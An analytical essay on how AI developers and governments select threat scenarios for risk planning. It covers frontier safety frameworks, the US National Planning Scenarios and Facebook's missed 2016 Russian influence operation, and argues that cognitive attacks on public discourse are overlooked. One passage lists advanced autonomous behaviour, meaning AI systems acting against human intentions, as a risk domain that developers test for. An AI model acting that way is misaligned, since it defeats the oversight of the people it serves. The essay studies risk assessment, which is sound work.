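# How AI threat scenarios are chosen, and which kinds of harm they leave out

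## What a threat scenario is and how a set of them is assembled

Threat modelling means finding, describing and ranking the ways people could do harm by using or attacking a system. It comes from computer security and national security, where defenders have to decide which attackers to prepare for. Companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted it because they cannot test a model for every danger before release and must choose which dangers to test for. They work from a list of threat scenarios, each describing a path from an actor, through a capability and a set of steps, to a specified harm. A scenario set is all the scenarios against which someone judges a system or a plan.

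In AI the list usually sits in a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI published the earliest ones in late 2023. By June 2025 more than a dozen companies had followed, by the count in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). (The Forum is an industry body; its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

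Most of the scenarios in these documents concern biological and chemical weapons or attacks on computer systems. Few concern cognitive attacks, which are attempts to do harm by changing what people believe, attend to or decide, without directly damaging bodies, property or computers. Some developers have never listed such attacks, and others have added or dropped them. Whether leaving them out is a mistake depends partly on how people draw up the lists.

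### Risk as a list of answers

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants ran into the problem of lists decades earlier. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that anyone who wants to know the risk of a course of action is really asking three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An answer to all three is a triplet (s, p, x): a scenario, its probability and a measure of the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

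R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

They add up the probabilities of all scenarios whose damage reaches a given level, and repeat the sum for each level to get a curve. They chose this over multiplying probability by consequence, which can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score. Damage can also have more than one dimension. Kaplan (1997) returned to the definition in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, with the example of a fire whose consequences were a sum of money, two injuries, environmental problems and a loss of reputation. The mathematics works just as well for harms other than deaths and financial losses.

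The sum, however, includes only the scenarios on the list. Suppose analysts list two scenarios that could cause damage above some level, with yearly probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, and report a total of 0.5 per cent. If they missed a third scenario with a probability of 0.4 per cent, the correct total is 0.9 per cent. Leaving that scenario out has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero, which few analysts would defend.

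Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, argued that the possible scenarios are infinite while any analysis is finite, and they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point but added that it applies equally to whatever one might do instead of building reactors. They proposed an extra category, "other", for every scenario not on the list. Analysts estimate its probability from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened in all the years of operation so far. This works tolerably for an industry with a long operating record, but much less well for frontier AI, where the record is about three years old. Three years without such an event rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates higher than about one a year.

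A list of scenarios doesn't need a separate entry for every variant. Each scenario is already a category ("pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes), and Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, use the term "reference scenario" for one that represents a set of likely accidents. A harm is therefore missing only if no scenario on the list can represent it. Plans for a natural pandemic cover much of what a city would need after a deliberate release of a pathogen. It is harder to think of a scenario about weapons or power cuts that would prepare a city as well for a cognitive attack.

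### Backward from the harm, forward from the model

Kaplan describes two main ways of finding scenarios. Analysts can start with an end state they fear and trace back what would have to happen first, producing a diagram that engineers call a fault tree. Or they can start with an initiating event and follow its possible consequences, producing an event tree. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and recommends tools of both sorts to AI developers. Threat modelling applies the same reasoning to cases where an adversary intends the harm, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They say a well-formed scenario specifies the initiating threat, the conditions it needs, the intermediate events in causal order, the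 barriers that might stop it and the final harm. A small example needs only an actor, a capability, a target and an effect.

An analyst who works backward starts with the harm, such as a week in which nobody in a city can safely drink the tap water, and then looks for possible causes. The operators might lose control of the treatment plant's computers. To cause this, an intruder would need a way in, perhaps the password of a maintenance contractor, who might hand it over in reply to a convincing message. A criminal gang hoping for a ransom would have a motive. The analyst considers the AI model last. It could write the message and help find weaknesses in the plant's software.

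An analyst who works forward starts with what the model can do. Suppose tests show that it can write thousands of persuasive messages at a time, each fitted to its recipient. The analyst then asks who would want to use that ability, and against whom. One answer is again the gang targeting the contractor. Another is a foreign intelligence service that leaves the plant alone and writes to the residents instead. It poses as their neighbours and convinces many of them that the utility is hiding contamination. They stop drinking water that is safe, and they ignore the utility when it later issues a genuine warning.

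The backward analyst could have found this second scenario, but only by starting from a different effect, such as a city that no longer believes its own utility. With a biological scenario added, and before anyone sorts them by importance, the set looks like this:

| Scenario | Actor | Capability | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | A small group with some laboratory training | Expert-level advice on laboratory work | The city's residents | An outbreak of disease |
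| Cyber | A criminal gang | Convincing messages and help in finding software flaws | The treatment plant's computers | A week without safe tap water |
| Cognitive | A foreign intelligence service | Personal persuasion on a large scale | The residents' trust in the utility | People refuse safe water and ignore the next real warning |

All three fit the same form. Touzet and colleagues chose a cognitive attack to illustrate the fault tree. Their top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises a democratic election. Beneath it they put convincing personalised fakes, human overseers who fail to detect them, targeting that brings them to persuadable voters, and recommendation algorithms that amplify them. Their event tree starts with the release of a model that is good at phishing and branches, depending on how well the defences hold, into outcomes ranging from a minor disruption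 to a widespread failure of the power grid. A cognitive scenario is no harder to write down than a cyber one, though its probability and damage may well be harder to estimate.

Each direction has its own bias. Backward reasoning depends on which end states analysts accept at the start. If they set a severity threshold, a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss that a scenario must be able to cause, they will include the cognitive scenario only when someone has traced it to illness or economic loss. Forward reasoning depends on what developers have thought to measure. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, with less systematic attention to how people get access to it and where they deploy it. This probably distorts analysis of the cognitive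 scenario most, because a persuasive message has no effect until it reaches a reader, which depends more on platforms and fake accounts than on the model.

### How developers narrow the set

The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process. Developers first conduct preliminary investigations and consult experts to find severe risks that deserve a closer look. They may start from a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, or from a model's capabilities, and the Forum advises doing both. Researchers then study the chosen domains in depth. They forecast when a capability will arrive, survey experts, hold workshops with AI researchers and specialists, run tabletop exercises in which participants play through a possible attack, and examine the history of comparable technologies. The result is a set of scenarios that specify the adversary's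 tasks, the model capabilities that would help with them and the other tools required.

The order of these steps matters because most of the methods are used in domains that somebody has already picked. The Forum gives biosecurity and cybersecurity as example fields for the workshops. Specialists from those fields will improve the biological and cyber scenarios, but they are less likely to think of the resident who has stopped trusting the water company. The Forum says some developers study how people use models after release or consult experts from outside the current domains, which could reveal unexpected harms. It gives no example of a domain that was added to a framework this way.

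According to the Forum, frontier frameworks are especially valuable for risks that share four features:

- Heightened marginal risk. The model must add danger beyond what people could already do with existing tools, such as search engines.
- Severity and scale, which the Forum glosses as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- Credibility. There must be a credible pathway to extreme harm, though it may be an unlikely one.
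- Velocity and irreversibility. The harm could be instantaneous, or impossible to undo once something has triggered it, so that developers would have little time to react.

The biological scenario arguably meets all four criteria, if the model helps the group past a step it could not manage alone. The cognitive scenario fits them less well. Influence operations are coordinated, usually concealed campaigns to shift opinion or behaviour. States ran them long before language models existed, so someone has to show what the model adds. The damage is also hard to express in lives or dollars, builds up slowly, and might be reversible, since a utility could win back its customers.

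These are real grounds for leaving out a slow loss of public trust, but some of them rest on choices that the Forum could have made differently. To show how governments define catastrophe, the Forum cites the British National Risk Register (more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage) and the American emergency agency FEMA, whose definition extends to severe effects on "national morale, and/or government functions". The Forum's own wording on severity is closer to the British one. On marginal risk, the Forum warns of "risk creep", where developers compare each new model only with what is already available, and many small increases can add up to a large one that no single comparison reveals. Such comparisons would miss a slow loss of public trust to which many models each contribute a little.

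The Forum also argues for a narrow scope on the grounds that governments generally acknowledge the risks in these frameworks, and international law already covers some of them, whereas cultural factors may shape how people see other AI risks. It does not mention public debate here, but the argument also applies easily to it. Nearly every government condemns nerve agent attacks, but governments may disagree about whether a particular campaign is legitimate or an influence operation.

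On this basis the Frontier Model Forum sees consensus emerging around three domains. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where the fear is that AI gives small groups abilities that only well-resourced actors used to have. The second is advanced cyber threats, above all against critical infrastructure. The third is advanced autonomous behaviour, meaning AI systems that act against human intentions or speed up their own development faster than institutions can respond. The Forum claims only that each member's framework covers at least two of the three, so "consensus" overstates the agreement. It also concedes that autonomous behaviour has no historical precedent and no established method of assessment. The domain is included anyway, presumably because the possible harm is so large. So a domain can make the list without a track record or a settled way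 of measuring the risk, and a lack of good measurements cannot by itself explain why the list omits attacks on public discourse, the shared means by which people argue and settle what is true.

The choice of scenarios then affects much of the other work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes companies using their cyber scenarios to design targeted tests and, where necessary, safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, on the exchange of confidential information between members, again gives CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and autonomy as examples of worrying capabilities. A harm outside these domains can easily have no test designed for it and no routine way for companies to warn each other about it.

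### Blind spots and reasoned exclusions

A harm can be missing from a set of scenarios because nobody considered it (a blind spot) or because people considered it and rejected it for reasons they can state (a reasoned exclusion). Either way, it counts as zero in the total. Addressing a blind spot takes a wider search, with other people involved or a catalogue of risks to check against, though none of the existing methods guarantees completeness. A reasoned exclusion calls for an argument about the reasons and an occasional check that they still hold, since a judgement such as "models add little to propaganda" can become outdated.

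The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes a similar distinction. Its draft guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments separates phenomena that nobody has recognised from factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method of including. Leaving out a known harm because it cannot be measured is a weakly reasoned exclusion, since difficulty of measurement is no evidence that the harm is small. OpenAI applies five criteria, compared with the Forum's four features, and measurability is one of them. The NRC guidance explains how to perform a conservative or bounding analysis of items missing from an assessment, which means assuming a pessimistic value and seeing what follows. The Forum describes no comparable step for AI.

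Kaplan and Garrick's triplets suggest that a good written exclusion would keep the scenario on the list with a low probability or damage figure beside it, so that the next analyst can revise the figure. Developers may also exclude a harm because another part of the company deals with it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that many developers have broader risk policies alongside their frameworks, so people may still be working on a harm that the framework omits. But that harm has no published threshold at which the company would consider holding a model back.

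A finished list does not show whether a missing harm was overlooked or deliberately left out. An outsider needs drafts, earlier versions or a stated rationale to tell which. The Forum supplies none of these for influence operations, which its 2025 report does not discuss. At least one of its members, OpenAI, had not overlooked them, since it had already listed persuasion as a separate category and then removed it.

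## The fifteen National Planning Scenarios of the United States

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States government drew up a list of imagined catastrophes to plan for. Outsiders can check much of how it did so, because several versions survive, along with a stated rationale and the authors' names. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a directive, HSPD-8, that called for a national preparedness goal covering both terrorism and natural disasters, and officials wrote the scenarios to support it. The early drafts were confidential, but several states accidentally posted one on their public websites, as the Associated Press reported in *Security Report Outlines Terror Scenarios* (2005). The trade news service Inside Defense later found two versions from April 2005 and one from March 2006 online. The March 2006 version, *National Planning Scenarios* (2006), contains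 fifteen scenarios.

### Who wrote them and for what

Members of a Scenarios Working Group under the White House Homeland Security Council wrote the scenarios. Janet Benini, the Council's director of response and planning, chaired the group, and the appendix lists about 70 other members. The departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security each supplied nine, the State Department five and NASA three. Others came from the departments of Energy, Health and Agriculture and from the Environmental Protection Agency. Nobody came from the Federal Communications Commission or from the board that ran American broadcasting abroad.

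The planners said they wanted "a minimum number of credible scenarios" to establish the range of response requirements. They weren't predicting these events, and they noted that neither the intelligence agencies nor the police knew of any specific plot of this kind. They reasoned that no country can stay fully prepared for everything, so it should build flexible capabilities that work across many emergencies and use a few demanding cases to decide how much of each it needs. The scenarios also gave agencies a common starting point for exercises, so that two cities rehearsing the same kind of attack would assume similar damage.

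The National Planning Scenarios acknowledged that a minimum list leaves out some threats, such as nuclear power plant incidents, industrial and transport accidents, and common natural disasters. A footnote gave two reasons for excluding nuclear plants: federal rules already required thorough emergency planning at each plant, and a reactor scenario would not carry over to other facilities such as chemical works. Readers can check both reasons. Propaganda and false information do not appear among the examples, and no footnote explains their absence.

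The choice of scenarios had financial consequences. Keith Bea of the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, described the system in its first months in *The National Preparedness System* (2005). Officials used the scenarios to derive a list of tasks, and then 36 "target capabilities" that state and local governments were supposed to have between them. States could still write their own scenarios, but from the 2006 fiscal year they had to adopt strategies consistent with the national goal to qualify for federal preparedness money, which came to roughly $3.6 billion in 2005.

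### What the scenarios counted

The fifteen consist of twelve deliberate attacks and three natural disasters. The figures below come from the 2004 version, as Bea summarised it.

| Type | Scenario | Deaths | Other projected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10-kiloton improvised bomb in a large city | No figure in the summary | 450,000 or more evacuees; hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Radiological | "Dirty bombs" in three cities | 180 | 20,000 people contaminated in each city; billions of dollars |
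| Biological attack | Anthrax spray | 13,000 deaths and injuries together | Billions of dollars |
| Biological attack | Pneumonic plague | 2,500 | 7,000 injuries; millions of dollars |
| Biological attack | Anthrax in food | 300 | 400 in hospital; millions of dollars |
| Biological attack | Foot-and-mouth disease | None | Huge loss of livestock; hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Chemical | Blister agent in a football stadium | 150 | 70,000 in hospital; $500 million |
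| Chemical | Attack on petroleum facilities | 350 | Up to 700,000 evacuees |
| Chemical | Sarin in office ventilation | 6,000 | 350 injuries; $300 million |
| Chemical | Chlorine tank explosion | 17,500 | 100,000 in hospital |
| Explosives | Bombs at an arena and on public transport | 100 | 450 in hospital |
| Cyber | Attacks on financial infrastructure | None | Millions of dollars |
| Natural | Pandemic influenza | 87,000 | 300,000 in hospital; $70–160 billion |
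| Natural | Magnitude 7.2 earthquake | 1,400 | 150,000 buildings destroyed; hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Natural | Category 5 hurricane | 1,000 | 1 million evacuees |

Ten of the fifteen scenarios are attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bea quotes the draft preparedness goal's justification that such scenarios present the gravest threat and call for the capabilities the country most lacks. Bea also reports the worry that the list gave too much weight to terrorism and too little to floods and storms, which happen far more often.

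Between 2004 and 2006 the planners revised many of the numbers but kept all fifteen headings. Estimated deaths rose from 2,500 to 9,553 for plague and from 300 to 500 for contaminated food. The planners replaced the single influenza estimate with two, 209,000 deaths in a moderate pandemic and 1.9 million in a severe one. Evidently, once a harm was on the list, analysts were willing to change their estimates of it by a factor of four or more.

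Each scenario in the 2006 text opens with a summary covering casualties, infrastructure damage, evacuation, contamination, economic impact and recovery time. A longer discussion of consequences follows, also under fixed headings, such as property damage and long-term health. None of these headings concerns trust in government or the working of politics. The planners did recognise such effects, writing that a nuclear explosion in an American city would "forever change the American psyche, as well as its politics and worldview", and that perhaps only historians, many years later, could address its real implications. For the anthrax attack, however, they calculated that 328,484 people would be exposed. Someone using the summaries to set budgets would find a figure for physical harm but none for political effects.

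A scenario did not need to involve deaths to get on the list. The planners expected foot-and-mouth disease to kill no people and the cyber attack to kill none directly, but they included both because of the economic damage and disruption. So they cannot have left out cognitive attacks only because those attacks kill no one.

### Fear, rumour and the confidence of the public

Public fear comes up often in the scenarios, usually as a problem for officials. After the anthrax release, many residents flee regardless of what health authorities advise, and officials have to issue guidance in more than a dozen languages. After the bombings, rumours are rampant until the responding agencies have a common understanding of events. In the foot-and-mouth scenario, the government runs a public campaign against fear and "the spread of misinformation about the disease".

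The influenza scenario goes further, because in its severe version public anxiety increases mistrust of government and people become less willing to follow health advice. This resembles the earlier example of residents who stop believing their water utility, except that here no one is deliberately causing the mistrust. The planners added a disclaimer, based on disaster research, that people do not panic as long as they have credible information and something useful to do. A hostile campaign would attack that condition by making the credible information look false or burying it under imitations. The scenario doesn't cover such a campaign.

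The cyber scenario comes closest to a cognitive attack. The "Universal Adversary", the planners' stand-in for any terrorist enemy, spends about two years taking over computers and then uses them to disrupt the internet. "The primary target is the confidence of the American people", the planners wrote, and the attack runs for months partly to keep it in the news. To restore confidence, officials have to repair systems and manage public perception. But the adversary never tells the public anything untrue. People lose confidence in online banking because it has become unreliable, and they regain it when engineers fix the network. An attack on public discourse has no equivalent repair, because people can keep believing a false story after someone exposes the forgery behind it.

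None of the fifteen scenarios has a cognitive attack as its main event, and the introduction doesn't indicate that the planners considered and rejected one. Someone may still have raised the idea. Only part of the companion volume on how the adversary prepares, *National Planning Scenarios: Attack Timelines* (2006), is public, and a propaganda element would be more likely to appear there than in the volume on emergency response.

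### The planners' best defence

The planners' strongest argument is that they were trying to work out how much of each resource the country needed. The influenza scenario does this well. It estimates that patients would need about 220,000 ventilators in the worst week of a severe pandemic and about 20,000 in the worst week of a moderate one. The national stockpile held 5,000. The plague scenario estimates that more than 28,000 people would fall ill, and that some 80 hospitals in the affected city could make room at short notice for about 3,000 extra patients, perhaps 200 of them in intensive care. Planners can use estimates like these to ask Congress for money, but it is much less clear what purchases they could have justified with a propaganda scenario.

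The existing 36 capabilities might also have covered part of the problem. Two of them concern emergency public information and public education, and an office that can issue accurate warnings quickly is useful whether a rumour starts accidentally or deliberately. The influenza scenario could serve as a reference scenario for public mistrust, in the sense Haugen and Rausand use the term for accidents.

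I find the second argument weaker than the first, because an accidental rumour does not adapt, whereas a hostile service can forge the health department's notices, see how officials respond and change its story. Officials could have estimated the size of the response needed for that as well. They could have asked how many hours a city needs to detect and rebut a forged evacuation order, in how many languages, and through whom if a third of residents don't believe the mayor. Those questions are no vaguer than several in the cyber scenario.

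The exclusion could also be defended on legal and political grounds. Americans have good reason to distrust a security department that takes an interest in their opinions, and a free press is supposed to correct falsehoods without the department's help. This would have been a respectable reason, but it doesn't appear in the published introduction.

### Netwar and the Cold War offices

*Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993), by John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, described this kind of attack a decade before the working group met. Both analysts were associated with the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Pentagon. The paper distinguished two kinds of conflict over information. In cyberwar, armed forces try to disrupt the enemy's information and communications while protecting their own. In netwar, one nation or society tries to disrupt or change what another's population knows,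 or thinks it knows, about itself and the world. The paper's examples of netwar included propaganda, deception of local media, political subversion and the infiltration of computer networks.

The fifteenth scenario targets the confidence of the population, as netwar does, but uses only the last of those means. The term "netwar" may have been of little help by then, because in later work Arquilla and Ronfeldt used it mainly for conflicts in which one side is organised as a loose network, such as a terrorist group or a protest movement. An official who met the word after September 2001 would probably have thought of al-Qaeda's structure before false news stories.

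The government also had practical experience of countering what Soviet officials called "active measures", covert influence work such as forgeries, front organisations and planted stories. In 1981 the Reagan administration set up the Active Measures Working Group to collect and expose examples. The State Department led the group, which included the CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon. Its best-known case was a Soviet campaign claiming that the American military had created the AIDS virus. The group published its evidence, American diplomats protested, and by late 1987 prominent Soviet scientists had distanced themselves from the story. The influenza scenario does not include a hostile state spreading lies about the disease.

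The group faded away as the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States Information Agency (USIA), which had presented the American case to foreign audiences since 1953 and had worked to counter disinformation, lasted longer. Congress abolished it in the Foreign Affairs Reform and Restructuring Act of 1998, and its information and exchange programmes moved into the State Department on 1 October 1999.

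This history makes it hard to believe that the government as a whole was unaware of the threat. The State Department, which had inherited the USIA's staff and files, had five seats on the scenarios' working group. The appendix lists only the members' departments, so their specialisms are unknown. The USIA's closure explains part of the omission, since a separate agency with its own director might have asked for a scenario. But the USIA worked abroad, and the law restricted it from directing its material at Americans. The Active Measures Working Group exposed foreign lies but had no duty to prepare American cities for them. The scenarios were meant to establish how much domestic capability the country needed, and although the United States had given up a capability to answer propaganda overseas, it had never built a domestic one. On this evidence, the most likely explanation is that the scenarios'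 working group overlooked a threat that other officials had handled for years. Only minutes or early drafts could confirm this.

The draft preparedness goal favoured threats for which the country was least prepared, which makes the omission of influence operations look worse. Five years after the USIA closed, they were arguably one of those threats, though the case for counting them among the gravest was much weaker.

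### What replaced the scenarios

In 2008 the National Response Framework grouped the fifteen scenarios into eight sets, which changed the headings more than the content. On 30 March 2011 President Barack Obama replaced the 2003 directive with Presidential Policy Directive 8, and the new system relied less on a fixed set of scenarios. The Department of Homeland Security carried out a Strategic National Risk Assessment and published an unclassified version that December. From 2012 states and cities followed a federal method for identifying their own threats and hazards.

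The assessment covered 23 kinds of national event: natural hazards, accidents and deliberate attacks. Two were cyber attacks, one against data and one against physical infrastructure, and none was an influence operation. The assessment considered more kinds of harm than the fifteen scenarios did, because analysts estimated psychological distress and social displacement as well as deaths, injuries, costs and environmental damage. But they included only events with a distinct beginning and end and an explicit link to homeland security, which ruled out chronic problems and slow social trends. The 2006 introduction had given no such reason for its omissions. The rule would admit a forged evacuation order but exclude most attacks on public discourse, whatever their size, including a five-year effort to persuade people that elections are rigged.

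Under the 2012 method, states and cities can add an influence operation to their own lists but do not have to. After the Russian operation during the 2016 election, the federal government dealt with such operations mostly outside the preparedness system. The FBI set up a Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017, and the Department of Homeland Security included a section on foreign influence in its October 2020 threat assessment. The assessment described the dangers but did not work out what capabilities were needed to respond to them. In 2022 the department announced a Disinformation Governance Board, paused it within weeks after critics called it a threat to free speech, and abolished it that August. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda abroad, closed in December 2024 when its legal authority lapsed. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI task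 force in February 2025.

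## The 2016 US election and the security teams that were looking elsewhere

US federal planners could assume that another office handled propaganda. The next large influence operation against Americans ran mostly on private companies' networks. The people defending those networks had trained in computer security, a field with its own list of threats.

### What counted as an attack

Computer security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* explains that confidentiality means only the people who should have access to data can get it, integrity means only appropriate people change data and systems, and only in appropriate ways, and availability means systems are ready when people need them. In 1981, the computer scientist Carl Landwehr had expressed the same idea as the threats of unauthorised disclosure, modification and withholding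 of information. He was addressing the needs of armed forces that were replacing paper files with computers. They worried about who could read or alter a document, and did not treat the truth of its contents as a computing question.

Software companies turned these properties into checklists. The best known, STRIDE, comes from Microsoft's *The Threats To Our Products*, a 1999 memo in which the company's Security Task Force recommended it to every product team. Engineers draw a diagram of a system, with its processes, data stores and outside connections, and look for six kinds of threat. Microsoft had previously asked its staff to brainstorm and found that they did much better with some structure. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) described the list of threats as "automatically determined" once the diagram existed. This helps engineers who are not security specialists,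 but they will rarely find a threat outside the six categories.

Suppose that someone in St Petersburg opens a Facebook account as an invented Texan and posts a false story about a mosque in Houston.

| STRIDE threat | What the attacker does | The false story |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be an existing person, program or site | The Texan does not exist, and the writer uses nobody else's account |
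| Tampering | Changes data or code without permission | The story appears exactly as its writer posted it |
| Repudiation | Does something and can later deny it | The site has a correct record of which account posted the story |
| Information disclosure | Shows data to someone who should not see it | The story reveals no secrets |
| Denial of service | Makes a system unavailable | Facebook keeps working |
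| Elevation of privilege | Gains abilities that an ordinary user lacks | Any user may post stories and buy advertisements |

Only the spoofing row is debatable. Facebook required people to use their real names, so the writer broke Facebook's rules and moderators could delete the account. But the writer logged in with the correct password for the account, which is all that authentication checks. A real Texan who posted the same story would not have broken the real-name rule.

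This is hardly a flaw for the products Microsoft had in mind, since nobody expects an operating system to protect its users from mistaken opinions. A social network is different because people use it to argue about politics, and an attacker can damage that debate even when every computer works correctly. Landwehr advised designers to state in advance which security properties they wanted, because systems with different goals have different needs.

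### Two early warnings

On 25 August 2000 a 23-year-old named Mark Jakob sent a forged email to Internet Wire, a company that distributes press releases. The email said falsely that the chief executive of Emulex, a maker of computer hardware, had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. Internet Wire published the release without checking it, and several financial news services passed it on. Emulex shares fell from $113 to $43 before trading stopped, cutting the company's market value by about $2.5 billion. By the end of the day the shares had recovered almost completely.

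In *Semantic Attacks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2000) used the hoax as an example of a new kind of attack. He described three waves of attack, using categories he credited to the military analyst Martin Libicki. Physical attacks hit wires and machines. Syntactic attacks exploit the logic of software, and security specialists had spent decades on them. Semantic attacks "target the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content". He predicted that semantic attacks would soon be more serious than the other two, and warned that digital signatures and integrity checks would not be enough, because people readily believe what they read.

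The Emulex forgery is an imperfect example, since a digital signature on the company's press releases might well have exposed it. The later steps fit Schneier's argument better, because the news services that repeated the story and the investors who sold were using their own systems as usual.

Cybenko, Giani and Thompson (2002), in *Cognitive hacking*, started from the same hoax. Cybenko, Giani and Thompson (2003), in the longer *Cognitive Hacking*, defined the term as an attack on a computer or information system that succeeds only if it changes what users perceive and how they then behave. They concluded that Landwehr's three threats did not cover such attacks well. A hacker who rewrites a news story on someone else's site has modified information without authority, but a person who puts false information on their own site has not. They proposed treating the whole web as one system whose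 integrity includes the correctness of what people read there. By that standard, fraud and propaganda can be attacks even when nobody breaks into anything.

They also pointed out that traditional security works before false information appears, by keeping intruders out, while the law acts after someone has relied on it. Few tools existed for the period in between. They acknowledged that their wider definition made it hard to distinguish manipulation from ordinary advertising. A security team can usually tell whether a login was authorised, but it is much harder to decide whether a political message violates "the norms of communication". That may be one reason the idea remained marginal in the field. The examples that both works discussed at length were also mostly frauds, in which the culprit wanted money and the loss could be calculated.

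### What the Russian operation did

In 2016 Russian operatives interfered with the American election in three ways. They probed state election systems, though the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that they changed any votes. Officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, stole emails from Democratic organisations and from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and released them through WikiLeaks and fake online personas. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media. Security teams knew how to look for the intrusions and attempted intrusions in the first two operations, but the IRA could do nearly all its work with ordinary accounts.

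The second volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) gives the fullest official account of the IRA. Planning began by 2014, when two employees travelled to the United States to gather intelligence. In spring 2015 the staff tested whether they could draw a crowd in New York by offering free hot dogs on Facebook. They later built pages for almost every side of American politics, including "Blacktivist", "Being Patriotic" and "Army of Jesus".

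In May 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used one Facebook page, "Heart of Texas", to advertise a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and another, "United Muslims of America", to advertise a counter-demonstration at the same place and time. Both groups came, and the confrontation turned into verbal abuse. Promoting the two events cost $200.

Early press coverage focused on the IRA's advertisements, which cost about $100,000 over two years. The committee thought this focus was misleading, because the organisation cost about $1.25 million a month to run and relied mostly on free posts: more than 61,500 on Facebook, 116,000 on Instagram and 10.4 million on Twitter. Most of this material was about race, immigration, guns and other divisive subjects. Of the 1,519 advertisements seen before the election, 77 mentioned Clinton or Donald Trump. Activity rose after election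 day, by 59 per cent on Facebook and 238 per cent on Instagram. The committee concluded that the IRA was supporting Trump at the Kremlin's direction, and that the election was one opportunity in a longer campaign to set Americans against each other.

The committee said the operatives used Facebook "exactly as it was engineered to be used". Facebook told senators that its recommendation system had sometimes suggested the IRA's content to people who followed similar pages.

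### What Facebook's security staff were searching for

A year after the election, Facebook's general counsel told senators that the company's threat intelligence team had been alert to Russian activity from the outset and had expected it to take familiar forms, such as breaking into accounts (Stretch, 2017, *Hearing Before the United States Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). During 2016 the team detected APT28, a hacking group that the American government links to the GRU, targeting employees of the main political parties. It warned the people at greatest risk and reported the activity to law enforcement. That summer it also noticed a new kind of activity, in which accounts connected with APT28 invented personas, under the name DC Leaks, to pass stolen material to journalists. Facebook removed the accounts.

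So the team caught the part of the operation that began with hacking and followed it as it turned into propaganda, but it had no such trail leading to the IRA. Facebook's systems for finding fake accounts might have helped. They disabled about 5.8 million in the United States in October 2016, but Stretch admitted that these tools did not yet reflect any knowledge of fake accounts devoted to social or political issues. The company learned of possible Russian advertising only after the election, from press reports and statements by members of Congress.

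Sandberg (2018), then Facebook's chief operating officer, told the Senate committee that the company had focused primarily on "traditional Russian cyber threats" before the election. Alex Stamos, its chief security officer until August 2018, wrote in a newspaper column that technology companies had concentrated so much on sophisticated attacks that "we overlooked less advanced but still effective propaganda operations" (Valley News, *Not only Facebook must change*, 2018). That same month, he wrote on Twitter that he had failed to prepare his employer, according to The Hill's *Former Facebook security chief* (2018).

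All three were explaining their own or their employer's conduct, and "we were looking elsewhere" is a gentler explanation than some others. Stamos's version deserves more weight because he blamed himself and because it agrees with what he had told security professionals in July 2017 at Black Hat, one of their main conferences. According to bubbva (2017), a blogger in the audience, he complained that the profession admires complicated attacks while real adversaries do the simplest thing that works. He defined abuse as "the technically correct use of technology to cause harm". *Facebook Security Chief*, MIT Technology Review's account of the same speech, reports that he called abuse an area that security specialists had traditionally neglected, and said that reused old passwords caused most account takeovers on Facebook.

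The omission at Facebook looks like a blind spot. No one involved has described a meeting at which the staff considered political fake accounts and judged them harmless. The staff removed fake accounts daily and had watched Russian hackers use personas, but they hadn't combined these into a scenario with a political purpose.

### The April 2017 paper

Facebook published its revised view in *Information Operations and Facebook* (2017), by Weedon, Nuland and Stamos of its security department. They announced that the department had expanded its focus from account hacking, malware, spam and financial scams to "more subtle and insidious forms of misuse", including attempts to manipulate civic discourse. They called influence operations "information operations".

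Facebook's 2017 paper "Information Operations and Facebook" divided an operation into targeted data collection, which usually means theft, the creation of true or false content, and "false amplification", in which coordinated fake accounts promote some voices and drown out or discourage others. Most of the amplifiers Facebook had seen were people rather than automated programs, because the work needed language skills and some grasp of local politics. The paper also explained that defences against spam were a poor fit because spammers have to earn back the cost of each account, while the sponsors of a political operation often don't.

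The paper therefore added a harm category to the security department's work, and the staff needed a way to recognise violations. They chose to judge accounts by their authenticity and behaviour, regardless of what the accounts said. The company then did not have to rule on whether political claims were true, and the process could be partly automated. By mid-April, improved detection had helped Facebook act against more than 30,000 fake accounts in France before the presidential election there.

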